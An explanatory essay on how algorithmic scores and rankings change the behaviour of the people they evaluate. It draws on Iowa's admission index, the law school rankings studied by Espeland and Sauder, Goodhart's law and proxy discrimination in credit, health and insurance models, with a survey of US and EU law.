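# Proxy features and reactivity: how algorithmic scores change the behaviour of the people they score

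## What does it mean to say that a classifier animates the people it evaluates?

Reactivity is the change in people's behaviour that comes from measuring, scoring or ranking them. The sociologists Espeland and Sauder, in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), used the idea to study how media rankings affected law schools. Economists and computer scientists study the same effect, often under other names, in the rules and algorithms that help decide who gets a college place, a loan or a job. Researchers study reactivity because a score becomes less accurate if people learn to raise it without gaining the quality it stands for, and because raising a score takes money, time and information that some people lack.

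### A student three points short

Iowa's three public universities use a published formula to admit residents of the state. The Iowa Board of Regents' *Regent Admission Index* (RAI) adds up three things:

$$\text{RAI} = 3 \times \text{ACT score} + 30 \times \text{grade point average} + 5 \times \text{years of core courses}$$

The ACT is a standardised test with a maximum score of 36. Grade point average has a maximum of 4.00, and core courses are year-long high-school classes in English, mathematics, natural science, social science, computer science and world languages. Students who took the SAT instead convert their score with a table. The university automatically admits residents who score at least 245 and have taken the minimum courses. It reviews applications below 245 individually and may accept them.

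Suppose a student has a grade average of 3.4, sixteen years of core courses and an SAT score of 1050, which converts to an ACT score of 20. The index is 102 + 80 + 60 = 242. Ten more points on the SAT, the smallest possible increase, would raise the ACT equivalent to 21 and the index to 245. Raising the grade average to 3.5 would have the same effect on the index. An extra year of computer science would raise it to 247, but an extra year of music would add nothing. The student can work this out in a few minutes because the Board provides a calculator next to the formula.

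The index is a classifier, a rule that takes recorded facts about a person and returns a decision or a score used to make one. Each recorded fact is a feature, and 245 is the threshold. The universities want to know whether the student will succeed in their courses, and this is the target quality. Nobody can observe it at the time of application, so the features stand in for it. The Board, the rule's designer, chose the three features because they predict academic success. A feature chosen for its correlation with the target quality is a proxy feature, whether or not it also helps to cause that quality. Four years of mathematics probably help a student through an engineering degree, while a Saturday spent resitting the SAT probably does not, but the formula cannot distinguish the two kinds of gain.

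The weights have legal force because the Iowa Board of Regents' *Rulemaking related to admission rules* (2026), in effect since August 2026, puts them into the state's administrative code. The rule leaves the minimum score for the Board to set. Students also have the option of withholding their SAT scores, in which case Iowa State University goes by grades and core courses (*There are endless paths to Iowa State*).

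### The claim and its two examples

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan argue in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (posted in 2018, published in 2019) that classifiers "both evaluate and animate their subjects". "Animate" here means that people do things they would not otherwise have done, because the classifier's rule exists and they have some idea of it. Much earlier work on algorithmic fairness took people's data as given and asked whether a feature was a proxy for a protected attribute, meaning that it carried information about race, sex or another legally protected trait. Hu and colleagues added that people also treat a classifier as a guide to action.

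The paper gives two examples. Admissions procedures that put heavy weight on the SAT encourage students who have the means to take preparation courses and sit the exam more than once. Lenders who treat existing lines of credit as a sign of creditworthiness encourage people to apply for more credit, if they can. Both examples concern who is able to respond as well as whether anyone does. Hu and colleagues use them as illustrations and present no evidence of their own for either. The body of the paper is a mathematical model in which it is harder for one group than for another to change its features.

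Both examples have since become stock cases. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reuse them in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. Podimata's (2025) survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, opens with applicants who open credit accounts before seeking a loan, retake tests, or switch schools to improve their class rank. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) starts from the premise that a rule for classifying people "reshapes the behavior it evaluates". Repeating the examples and the premise adds no support for the claim, although Podimata also cites empirical studies that document strategic adaptation in several fields. Establishing how far the claim holds for admissions tests or credit requires evidence specific to each.

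### Five premises

It is easier to say what such evidence would have to show once the claim is in pieces. It rests on five premises, any of which could be false in a particular case:

1. The score rests on features that people can alter.
2. People know, or can guess, which features count.
3. The outcome is worth the effort of altering them.
4. A person can alter the feature without altering the target quality.
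5. Some people have the means to alter the feature and others do not.

A classifier animates people to change their behaviour when they can alter the features it uses, know something about its rule, and have something worthwhile to gain. Their response threatens accuracy when those features are imperfect proxies for the quality being judged, and it threatens fairness when some people have greater means to respond than others.

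If all five hold, the Iowa index would favour students whose parents can pay to raise their scores. Take two students at 242 who are equally ready for college. One family pays for coaching and a second sitting, and that student reaches 245. The other stays at 242 and goes to individual review. The Board could try to offset the coaching by raising the threshold to 248, but then a student who starts at 246 and cannot pay would lose an automatic place. Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for their model. The coached scores would also enter the records that the universities later use to check or refit the formula.

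Much of this no longer applies if people cannot alter the features. If a formula used only date and place of birth, the student could do nothing to change the score. People might still stay away, however. Pagan and colleagues describe a college whose low admission rate for one group discourages members of that group from applying in the next round. This changes who the classifier evaluates without changing anyone's features.

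People can know more or less of the rule that scores them, and Iowa's applicants can know nearly all of it. Podimata notes that most models assume full knowledge, although people seldom have it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* argues from the case of credit scoring that secrecy does not remove the incentive to game the rule. When lenders hide the classifier, people try to learn it and then game what they have learned. But partial knowledge does make the response less sharp. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* shows that perfectly informed, rational people would produce sudden jumps in the aggregate data, and that such jumps are often missing from real data. In Iowa, such a jump would mean many applicants at exactly 245 and hardly any at 243 or 244. People who guess the rule wrongly may put just as much effort into features that do not count, and the classifier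 would then animate them even though their scores stayed the same.

Whether the outcome is worth the effort depends on a comparison that most of this literature writes in the same way, here in Podimata's notation:

$$u(x,\hat{x};f) = \mathrm{val}(\hat{x};f) - \mathrm{cost}(x,\hat{x})$$

A person with features $x$ presents features $\hat{x}$ to the classifier $f$, and the net benefit $u$ is the value of the result minus the manipulation cost, which covers everything the person gives up to make the change. With a threshold, such as Iowa's 245 for admission, the person gets all of the value on reaching it. A student at 242 therefore has a reason to resit the SAT, a student at 260 has none, and a student at 180 would need 22 more ACT points and will probably not try. If every extra point brought some benefit, as when a lender sets interest rates by score, all three would have a reason to raise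 their scores. Iowa's individual review also lowers the stakes, since reaching 245 guarantees admission to someone who might have got in anyway.

It is harder to judge how much is at stake for the people scored when officials see a score but decide for themselves. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, randomly varied which of two models' scores admissions officers saw. Applicants with higher displayed scores were admitted more often under both models. That association alone does not show how much the scores influenced decisions, because it would also appear if the officers had ignored them and looked for the same qualities themselves.

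The fourth premise, the gap between feature and target quality, separates gaming, which changes only the feature, from improvement, which changes the feature by raising the target quality. Under Iowa's rule, a student who learns more algebra and earns a better grade has improved. But high schools assign the codes that determine which of their courses count as core, so a school could game the rule by giving a core code to an undemanding class, which would raise its students' index without teaching them anything extra. The Iowa Board of Regents says it expects the codes to reflect the real content of the courses and warns that schools that misuse them will hurt their own students' chances at university. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes the wider point that organisations and whole institutional systems, as well as individuals, may optimise for a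 metric in ways that distort its purpose.

Sorting real behaviour into the two kinds is difficult. Pagan and colleagues treat both SAT preparation and the opening of extra credit lines as gaming, because they take each to change only the observed features. This is plausible for credit lines but an assumption for SAT preparation, since a course that taught students mathematics they later needed would also change the underlying quality. They also concede that the line is hard to draw, and that many models are written as if the underlying quality changed when the modellers mean only the observed features.

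If every way of raising the feature also raised the target quality, a designer could welcome the response, because the score would stay accurate while still animating people. Unequal means would still matter. A student who could not afford the useful course would miss both the learning and the place. Hu and colleagues make this point in their discussion, and add that unequal access may even be a worse problem when the response makes candidates better, since the resulting differences then look justified.

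If students instead had equal means, and could all buy exactly three index points at the same price, one worth paying, the Board could raise the threshold to 248 and admit the same students as before. Those who started between 245 and 248 would waste money keeping their places, but nobody would gain or lose one. In practice, students can differ in money, free time or information. Podimata distinguishes models in which groups face different costs from models in which they understand the rule differently. A student whose school counsellor never mentions the index has the second kind of disadvantage, even if the resit is free.

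### Two effects that look like reactivity

A classifier can treat people unfairly even when nobody has responded to it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits a well-known case that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, in which health systems used a commercial tool to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Such tools often predict future medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients were less likely to enter the programme than white patients with the same level of need, because white patients had better access to treatment and therefore higher medical costs. The error was in the records before anyone built the tool, so it did not come from patients responding to the tool. Predicting a more direct measure of need reduces it. Reactivity causes errors later, once people respond to the classifier. A classifier may be accurate on last year's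 applicants, whose behaviour it did not influence, and fail on this year's because they have learned what it rewards.

The other effect comes directly from the decision. A refused loan can leave a family short of food, and the family's finances then look worse to the next lender, although nobody in it has changed anything to suit a scoring rule. A South African experiment measured this kind of effect by reversing refusals. *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes 787 applicants whom a lender had turned down but did not consider hopeless risks. The lender's staff reconsidered a randomly chosen part of the group, and branches made loans available to 53 percent of those reconsidered. Six to twelve months later, employment and income were higher in the reconsidered group,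 even though the standard contract charged 200 percent a year. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) also reports less hunger and poverty among the borrowers.

Everyone in that experiment had applied before the random draw and under the same rule, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of the decision, not what people had done beforehand to look creditworthy. The decision also changed what later lenders could see. J-PAL reports that having a credit history, and therefore a credit score, raised the chance of a later loan approval by 19 percent, while the experiment had no effect on the level of the score. Someone who saw only the credit files could easily have mistaken that change for a deliberate effort by applicants to look creditworthy.

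The two effects can also occur together. A lender that charges risky borrowers more interest directly makes their default more likely, and may also lead other people to open credit lines to look safe. Performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict, covers both effects. Its central device, the distribution map, assigns to each model the distribution of data that results from deploying it, but does not specify how the change comes about (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). This generality is useful for proving theorems, but it means the map alone can't test the claim of Hu and colleagues, because a shift in the data after a score comes into use could come from people responding to the rule, from decisions altering their lives, or from both.

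## Where does the idea of reactivity come from?

Researchers treated reactivity as a problem in their studies before they began to study it in its own right. Psychologists who observe or question people may change how those people behave, which can spoil the results. Someone who keeps a food diary for a study, for example, may eat differently because of it. Policymakers and managers often hope to change behaviour when they publish performance figures, as Kaidesoja (2022) notes in *A theoretical framework for explaining the paradox of university rankings*. Espeland and Sauder explained how a published measure changes the people or organisations it measures, a question that performative prediction leaves open.

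### The law school rankings

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* published its first college rankings in 1983 and began annual rankings of graduate and professional schools in 1990. *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021) recounts that Espeland took up the subject after a former law school dean described how much the rankings affected law schools. The rankings were recent enough that long-serving staff could compare the schools before and after their introduction. Espeland and Sauder interviewed deans, admissions and careers staff, professors and students, and Sauder also worked on admissions statistics. Some people they approached praised the project but would not let their own schools be studied.

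The magazine gives each school a single score. Kaidesoja reports the weights for 2014, when the formula had kept the same basic structure since the 1990s:

$$\text{score} = 0.40R + 0.25A + 0.20P + 0.15F$$

Here $R$ is reputation, $A$ is selectivity in admissions, $P$ is graduates' success in finding jobs and $F$ is faculty resources. The magazine standardises the four components and rescales the total to a maximum of 100.

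Espeland and Sauder use the term commensuration for turning different qualities into one number. In the magazine's formula for ranking law schools, one standardised point of reputation is worth 1.6 points of selectivity, and good teaching doesn't count. The formula also fixes each school's exact position relative to every other, so a school can fall because a rival rose. Espeland gives the example of a law school that specialises in public service, or in training people whom the profession used to shut out. The magazine applies the same formula to that school as to every other, so the school can lose rank by doing well at what it set out to do.

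The two mechanisms in the 2007 article are commensuration and the self-fulfilling prophecy. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) defined the second as a false belief that prompts behaviour which makes it true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a solvent bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. He also gave a real example. American unions excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers, which left many of them with little work except strikebreaking. Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers, and Merton took this as evidence that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking.

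Rankings can work in the same way. Suppose two law schools are equally good, and a tenth of a point of noise puts one ahead. Applicants with high test scores choose the higher-ranked school, its selectivity rises, and by the following year the difference is real. Sauder and Lancaster (2006), in *Do Rankings Matter?*, studied law school admissions and concluded that rankings magnify small, statistically random distinctions into differences between schools. The 2007 article describes other ways this can happen. Academics who fill in the magazine's reputation survey may know little about most schools and fall back on last year's ranks, universities may allocate money by rank, and schools may remodel themselves on the formula. Merton's definition covers these cases only where the original difference was false or exaggerated. If one school was already much better, its high rank was accurate from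 the start, even if the rank then helped it further.

### Money, work and numbers

The article sorts the effects on schools into three groups: schools move resources, redefine work and game the numbers. Espeland and Sauder's *Rating the Rankings* (2009), a shorter account of the research, gives examples of each.

Reputation carries the most weight in the ranking, so many law schools spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures that they mail only to staff at other schools. Administrators said the money would be better spent on salaries, scholarships or lower tuition, but most were afraid of dropping in rank if they cut back. Most also admitted they rarely read the brochures they received, and one dean threw them straight into the recycling. Many schools also moved scholarship money from students in need to students with high scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test,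 because the ranking counts the average score of the entering class.

Because of the rankings, careers staff spent more time tracking down the job status of every graduate and less time counselling students and contacting employers. Some felt torn between advising a student to wait for a better job and wanting that student to count as employed when the figures were due. People who failed to improve the figures could lose their jobs.

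Some schools gamed the rankings by moving admitted students with low test scores into part-time or night programmes, which kept those scores out of the selectivity figures. Others encouraged or required professors to take leave in spring, because the student-faculty ratio is calculated in autumn. One college offered new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher for a $1 donation, to raise the share of alumni who gave. *U.S. News* and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules on reporting jobs, so that work in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as work in a law firm. Sauder did not expect this to end the gaming and called it "a continual game", according to GSRA's *Engines of anxiety* (2016), an article on the pair's later book.

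The interviews are better evidence of how the effect works than of how large it is. Deans have little reason to invent stories about wasting money on brochures, so those accounts are credible. But nobody can tell from interviews how much need-based aid the schools would have cut without the magazine's rankings.

### Schools that resisted

Some institutions resisted the rankings. In 2007 twelve colleges refused to fill in the magazine's reputation survey, and nineteen elite liberal arts colleges pledged to keep the rankings out of their promotional material. Law school deans had also tried to resist early on, but Espeland explains that they failed because they could not control where applicants applied and enrolled. Applicants had little power individually, but their choices fed into the next ranking, so a dean who ignored the ranking still had to deal with applicants who followed it.

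In the 2021 interview, Espeland saw no sign that anyone would meaningfully disrupt the rankings. But in November 2022 the law schools at Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop supplying data to *U.S. News*, and many others followed. The magazine changed its formula in response but kept ranking the schools using public data.

The number of rankings also affects how strongly schools respond. Business schools face half a dozen prominent rankings, and Espeland and Sauder found that this leaves them freer than law schools, where one magazine has a near monopoly on rankings. A business school can build its reputation around the ranking that suits it best, and a random drop in any one ranking matters less.

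Kaidesoja thinks the account needs additions. University rankings have grown more influential even as academics have published more criticism of them, and Kaidesoja explains this partly by how outsiders think. Prospective students and policymakers read a ranking like a league table in sport and rely on it for part of their decision. This would help to explain why outside pressure continues even when everyone inside a university distrusts the numbers.

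Espeland now thinks the account she wrote with Sauder underplays how numbers help produce what they measure. Sauder sees self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration as useful concepts, with room for others, rather than as a model. He also suspects that deans' attitudes have changed. Many of the deans they interviewed remembered life before the rankings and felt trapped by them, whereas newer deans may accept them as part of the job. Both think judgement survives in hiring and tenure decisions in American departments, where colleagues still read the candidate's work and argue about it, even if they later translate their decision into numbers for administrators.

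### Correlations that break and people who change

Writers on reactivity often cite Campbell's law, Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique as if they were one idea, but they make different claims.

According to the psychologist Donald Campbell's law, which Kaidesoja quotes, the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, illustrate both effects. Officers corrupt the indicator when they leave complaints unrecorded. They can also corrupt the justice process by helping a burglar get a lighter sentence in return for confessing to other burglaries, including some the burglar may not have committed. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed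 at general competence, but would lose that value once the scores became the goal. He admitted that most of the evidence for the law was anecdotal.

Goodhart's law came out of British monetary policy. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes how a new approach adopted in 1971 went badly. In the early 1970s central banks chose to target the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many such relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the bank had chosen. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a pattern in the statistics tends to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. The law concerns correlations that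 someone tries to use for control. Unlike Campbell's law, it does not claim that the underlying process is damaged. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is broader and more absolute than Goodhart's remark.

Robert Lucas gave a reason for such failures in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The models that economists used to compare policies assumed that the relationships they had estimated would stay fixed when policy changed. Those relationships come from people's decisions, however, and people decide differently when they expect a different policy. One of Lucas's examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In simplified notation:

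$$y = \bar{y} + b(\Delta p - \pi)$$

Output $y$ exceeds its normal level $\bar{y}$ only when actual inflation $\Delta p$ exceeds the inflation $\pi$ that people expected. If each point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5 percent ($b = 0.5$) and people expect 2 percent inflation, then 4 percent inflation puts output 1 percent above normal. An economist with data from such years might recommend permanent 4 percent inflation, but the gain would disappear once people expected it.

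Nobody in this example cheats or even tries to hit a target, and Lucas accepted that the same models could be good at short-term forecasts. A classifier may be similar. Iowa's records might show that students with an extra year of core courses do better at university. This would help to predict how next year's applicants will do if they choose courses for the same reasons as before, but it would not show how well students would do if they took the extra year because the formula rewards it.

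The philosopher Ian Hacking wrote about changes in kinds of people. Hacking's essay *Making Up People* (2006) describes how a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality around 1970. More unhappy people then showed the symptoms. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was seventeen, and psychiatrists revised their idea of the condition to match. Hacking calls this a looping effect. People who know about a classification may come to experience themselves differently, and the experts must then change the classification. A looping effect requires no reward, and there may be no earlier correlation for it to break.

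These differences affect what a designer would notice. When Goodhart's law applies, a score's predictions get worse, and a check on recent data can reveal the decline. A self-fulfilling prophecy makes the score look right. If a lender wrongly treats a group as risky and charges its members so much that they default, the records will support the lender's belief. Merton warned that the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof. He called the reverse case a "suicidal prophecy", in which a prediction changes behaviour in a way that prevents it from coming true.

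### From ranked schools to scored people

A law school's staff know its rank and the main parts of the formula, and they can work out which parts are easiest to change. An Iowa applicant with the Board's calculator is in much the same position. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software may never learn that they were scored, let alone how. Lucas argued that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy only when both groups understand the policy in the same way. It is harder to predict how people will respond when they have to guess the rule.

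Schools also have means that individuals lack. A law school can raise its average LSAT score without teaching anyone anything, by offering scholarships to applicants who already have high scores, whereas an applicant has to change their own features. A school also employs staff to manage its numbers and gets a new rank every year, while a student may apply to college once and must find the time and money for another test.

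Rankings also make schools compete, since one can rise only if another falls, but any number of students can qualify under Iowa's fixed threshold of 245. Scores create similar competition when places are limited, as at a selective college. Ranks are public, so applicants, employers and donors can all react to them. Usually only the institutions that use a person's score see it, so a self-fulfilling prophecy would have to work through their decisions, as it does with the overcharged borrower.

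Commensuration applies to algorithmic scores almost unchanged. The Iowa index makes one ACT point worth a tenth of a grade point, just as the magazine's formula trades reputation against selectivity. Hacking's looping effect applies less easily, because it depends on people knowing how others classify them and coming to see themselves that way. Few people would define themselves by an index score of 242, though some might come to think of themselves as "not college material".

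Rankings of institutions can also change how those institutions score individuals. Because *U.S. News* counts the average LSAT score of the entering class, law schools put more weight on the test when they award scholarships. Applicants then have more reason to prepare for the LSAT and retake it, even though the magazine ranks only the schools.

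## What is a proxy feature, and why does using one invite a response?

### Two meanings of one word

Many lenders consider how long an applicant has had credit, because someone who has handled debts for twenty years has had longer to show that they repay than someone who opened a first card last spring. This makes length of credit history a proxy feature for repayment. It is also a proxy for age, because nobody aged 25 has a twenty-year history, and for national origin, because American credit files usually omit what recent immigrants borrowed and repaid abroad. US credit law prohibits discrimination on either of these protected attributes, with some exceptions for age.

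Researchers who study how people game scores usually use "proxy" to mean a feature that stands in for the target quality, while those who study algorithmic fairness often mean one that stands in for race, sex or another protected attribute. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, note the difference and choose the fairness meaning. They count a feature as a proxy if it correlates with a protected class, whether or not the decision-maker adopted it as a substitute for something hard to observe.

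The high-school diploma in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971, was a proxy feature in both senses. Duke Power required a diploma for its better jobs as a sign of competence, although diplomas had little to do with competence in those jobs. In North Carolina, where the company operated, the 1960 census found that 34 percent of white men and 12 percent of Black men had finished high school. Having a diploma correlated with race strongly enough that the requirement excluded most Black workers.

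A feature can also be a proxy in one sense but hardly in the other. An exam score might be unrelated to any protected attribute and still lead people to pay for months of coaching. A zip code may reveal a good deal about an applicant's race, yet Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, expect little gaming of it because moving costs so much.

### From the records to the decision

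Cofone and Strandburg trace a score from the underlying records to the decision to show where gaming can occur. In their example, an imaginary parole board wants to know whether a prisoner released early would commit a violent crime before the original sentence ended. To produce a score, the designer has to make three substitutions, which Cofone and Strandburg call layers of proxies.

| Substitution | In the parole example | How it can go wrong | What the prisoner can do |
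|---|---|---|---|
| Records for features | A database entry for the prisoner's work history | Informal jobs are missing | Falsify the entry, which is rarely possible |
| Features for a predicted outcome | Arrests, work history, gang ties and conduct in prison for the likelihood of rearrest | The features leave out something important, or the training cases are unrepresentative | Change the behaviour behind the features |
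| Predicted outcome for the target quality | Rearrest for violent crime | Police miss many offenders and arrest some innocent people | Nothing, because the designer chooses the outcome |

Designers often choose a poor outcome to predict because they have no data on a better one. For example, police records show arrests but not every crime. Violent rearrests are rare, so there may be too few cases to predict them well. The designer may then settle for predicting rearrest for any offence, which is easier but further from what the board wants to know.

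Prisoners rarely enter their own data. Cofone and Strandburg think the same is true of most people scored by automated systems, so they expect little outright falsification. Institutions often have more control over their records, as law schools had over their job figures and Iowa's high schools have over core codes.

Usually, then, a person has to change the behaviour behind a feature. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this can fool the decision-maker only when the feature is loosely tied to the target quality. In their example, an employer wants to promote someone who will work hard as a supervisor. Any employee can promise to work hard, so the promise is worthless as evidence. Working hard for a few weeks after the employer announces the vacancy is better evidence because it takes effort, but the employee may slack off once promoted. A feature works well when people with the target quality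 can easily acquire the feature and people without the quality cannot.

Using a proxy feature invites a response because the proxy may be easier to improve than the quality it stands for. If a lender could observe likelihood of repayment directly, applicants could get a better decision only by becoming more likely to repay. When the lender relies on a proxy instead, applicants have a reason to look for easier ways to improve it.

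A strong correlation in past data does not remove this problem. Cofone and Strandburg mention a gang hangout that correlates closely with drug trafficking until the gang learns that police are watching it and meets elsewhere. The correlation was strong because the gang had not yet had a reason to move. A designer who picks features by their predictive power on old data could easily choose one like this. The designer needs to know how difficult or expensive it would be for people to change the feature while the target quality stayed the same, but old data may contain no examples of anyone trying.

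Machine learning makes gaming easier in some ways and harder in others. An interviewer who notices that every candidate has started wearing a suit can stop giving credit for suits, but an algorithm keeps giving the same credit until somebody changes it. A weakness in a widely used algorithm also affects far more decisions than one gullible interviewer does. But a model may combine hundreds of features in ways few people understand, and someone who wants a better score may have to change several of them together. Cofone and Strandburg therefore consider the effort and expense of making all the changes together, even if some are easy on their own, and use this to argue against blanket secrecy about scoring rules. Applicants scored by Iowa's index don't face this difficulty, because it has only three inputs and a public calculator.

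### Health spending as a stand-in for need

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues analysed a health-care tool whose designers had chosen the wrong outcome to predict, spending instead of need. The researchers studied records from 2013 to 2015 for nearly 50,000 primary-care patients at a large academic hospital.

Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the system automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients above that cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost.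 At equal scores, this version reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84 percent.

Patients did not choose spending as the outcome and could not have corrected that choice by changing their behaviour. The designers left race out of the inputs, but this did not prevent the disparity.

### Why deleting the protected attribute does not remove its influence

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) explains how a protected attribute can influence a model that never receives it. Its hypothetical example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Its members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers.

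Suppose carriers of a genetic variant cost the insurer $1,000 a year more than other customers, and 30 percent of the Facebook group's members are carriers, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. A model with genetic results would add $1,000 to each carrier's bill and nothing for membership. Without those results, it would add $280, the average extra cost of a member, to every member's bill, including the 70 percent who don't carry the variant. If the insurer then banned data on the group, the model would give weight to whatever else carriers tended to have in common, which would probably be harder to recognise as genetic information.

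Prince and Schwarcz call this proxy discrimination. They define it as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of that disproportionate effect. The insurer need not intend this or even know about it. An analyst can test for it by adding the protected attribute to the model and checking whether the suspect feature still helps to predict claims. Membership would probably stop helping once the model included genetic risk. It would probably still help if the model included race instead, so the insurer would be discriminating by proxy on genetics but not on race, even if Black customers paid more.

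Datta and colleagues propose a definition that an auditor can apply to a program's code. They look for a step in the program whose result is strongly associated with the protected class and affects the final decision. They measure the association as follows:

$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X\mid Z) + H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

Here $X$ is the result of the step and $Z$ is the protected class. $H(X,Z)$ is the uncertainty about the two together, and $H(X\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Z$ is known. The measure is 1 if each perfectly predicts the other and 0 if they are independent.

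Suppose a town has four zip codes of equal size, two entirely white and two entirely Black. If a bank's program checks whether applicants live in a white zip code, the answer matches their race exactly and $d = 1$. If it checks whether they live in one of two particular zip codes, one white and one Black, perhaps because both are suburbs, then $d = 0$. Both programs use zip codes, but only the first uses them as a proxy for race. A bank could also disguise its use of race by making offers to Black applicants who have shown little interest in borrowing, so that offers no longer correlate with race overall. An auditor could not detect this by comparing offer rates, but one who could read the program would find the step that separates the zip codes by race.

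A model can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes Evolv, a company that predicted how long employees would stay in a job. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. It dropped distance after recognising that it could correlate strongly with race, because American cities are racially segregated, but other companies kept it. A model that used distance would meet Datta and colleagues' definition if the correlation was strong enough, but it would not meet Prince and Schwarcz's if long commutes made people of every race equally likely to quit.

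In their law review article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strongly a feature must correlate with a protected class before it is worrying, or how relevant to the job it must be to justify using it anyway. They describe models like Evolv's as "too good", because the problem comes from accurate predictions in an unequal society. They conclude that reform would require rethinking what discrimination and fairness mean, as well as rooting out prejudice.

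Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares these and other definitions and does not find that any one of them is correct. He also warns that there are so many ways to measure an association that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label almost any feature a proxy. Datta and colleagues' method finds the places where a program uses a proxy for a protected attribute, and people then decide whether each use is acceptable.

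Deleting a protected attribute can also make a model easier to game, because the model may then rely on a substitute that people can change. People can't change their genes, but they can easily leave a Facebook group that an insurer's model uses in place of genetic information. Members who learned that membership raised their premiums might leave, and the insurer's prices would then stop matching the risk. Those who left would also lose the benefits of the group, and Prince and Schwarcz list the chilling of socially valuable behaviour among the harms of proxy discrimination. However, people are less likely to discover and respond to a more obscure substitute.

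### The law in 2025 and 2026

US law has dealt with proxies for protected attributes in two main ways. A decision-maker who uses one on purpose commits disparate treatment, as lenders did when they refused to serve mainly Black districts. Disparate impact covers a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever the intention. An employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity, but still loses if it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

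The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement since April 2025. That month President Trump ordered agencies to end its use "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", and the Justice Department then repealed its own disparate-impact regulations, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026). In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change took effect in July. Under the new official comment, quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, neutral criteria break the rule only when a lender intentionally uses them as proxies for protected attributes. A lender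 would not be liable if its model found such a proxy without anyone intending it, as in Prince and Schwarcz's example. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims, as Berry reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

Private plaintiffs can still sue for disparate impact under the employment statute. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, a federal court allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed and in 2025 gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action. The credit rule does not change the Fair Housing Act or state law, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes, and courts may strike it down. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn it on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump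 Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this is the second such challenge.

European Union law still covers unintended effects. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral criterion that puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The AI Act of 2024 also contains a duty for developers of high-risk systems, including those that score people for credit, jobs or education, to examine their training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

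### What an audit on past data misses

A feature may differ between groups before anyone responds to the rule. Hu and colleagues contrast this passive effect with reactivity. A single feature, such as length of credit history, can produce both. People cannot backdate an account, but parents with an old credit card can add a child as an authorised user, and some scoring models then count the card's age in the child's favour. This doesn't help someone whose parents have no old card, perhaps because the parents are recent immigrants.

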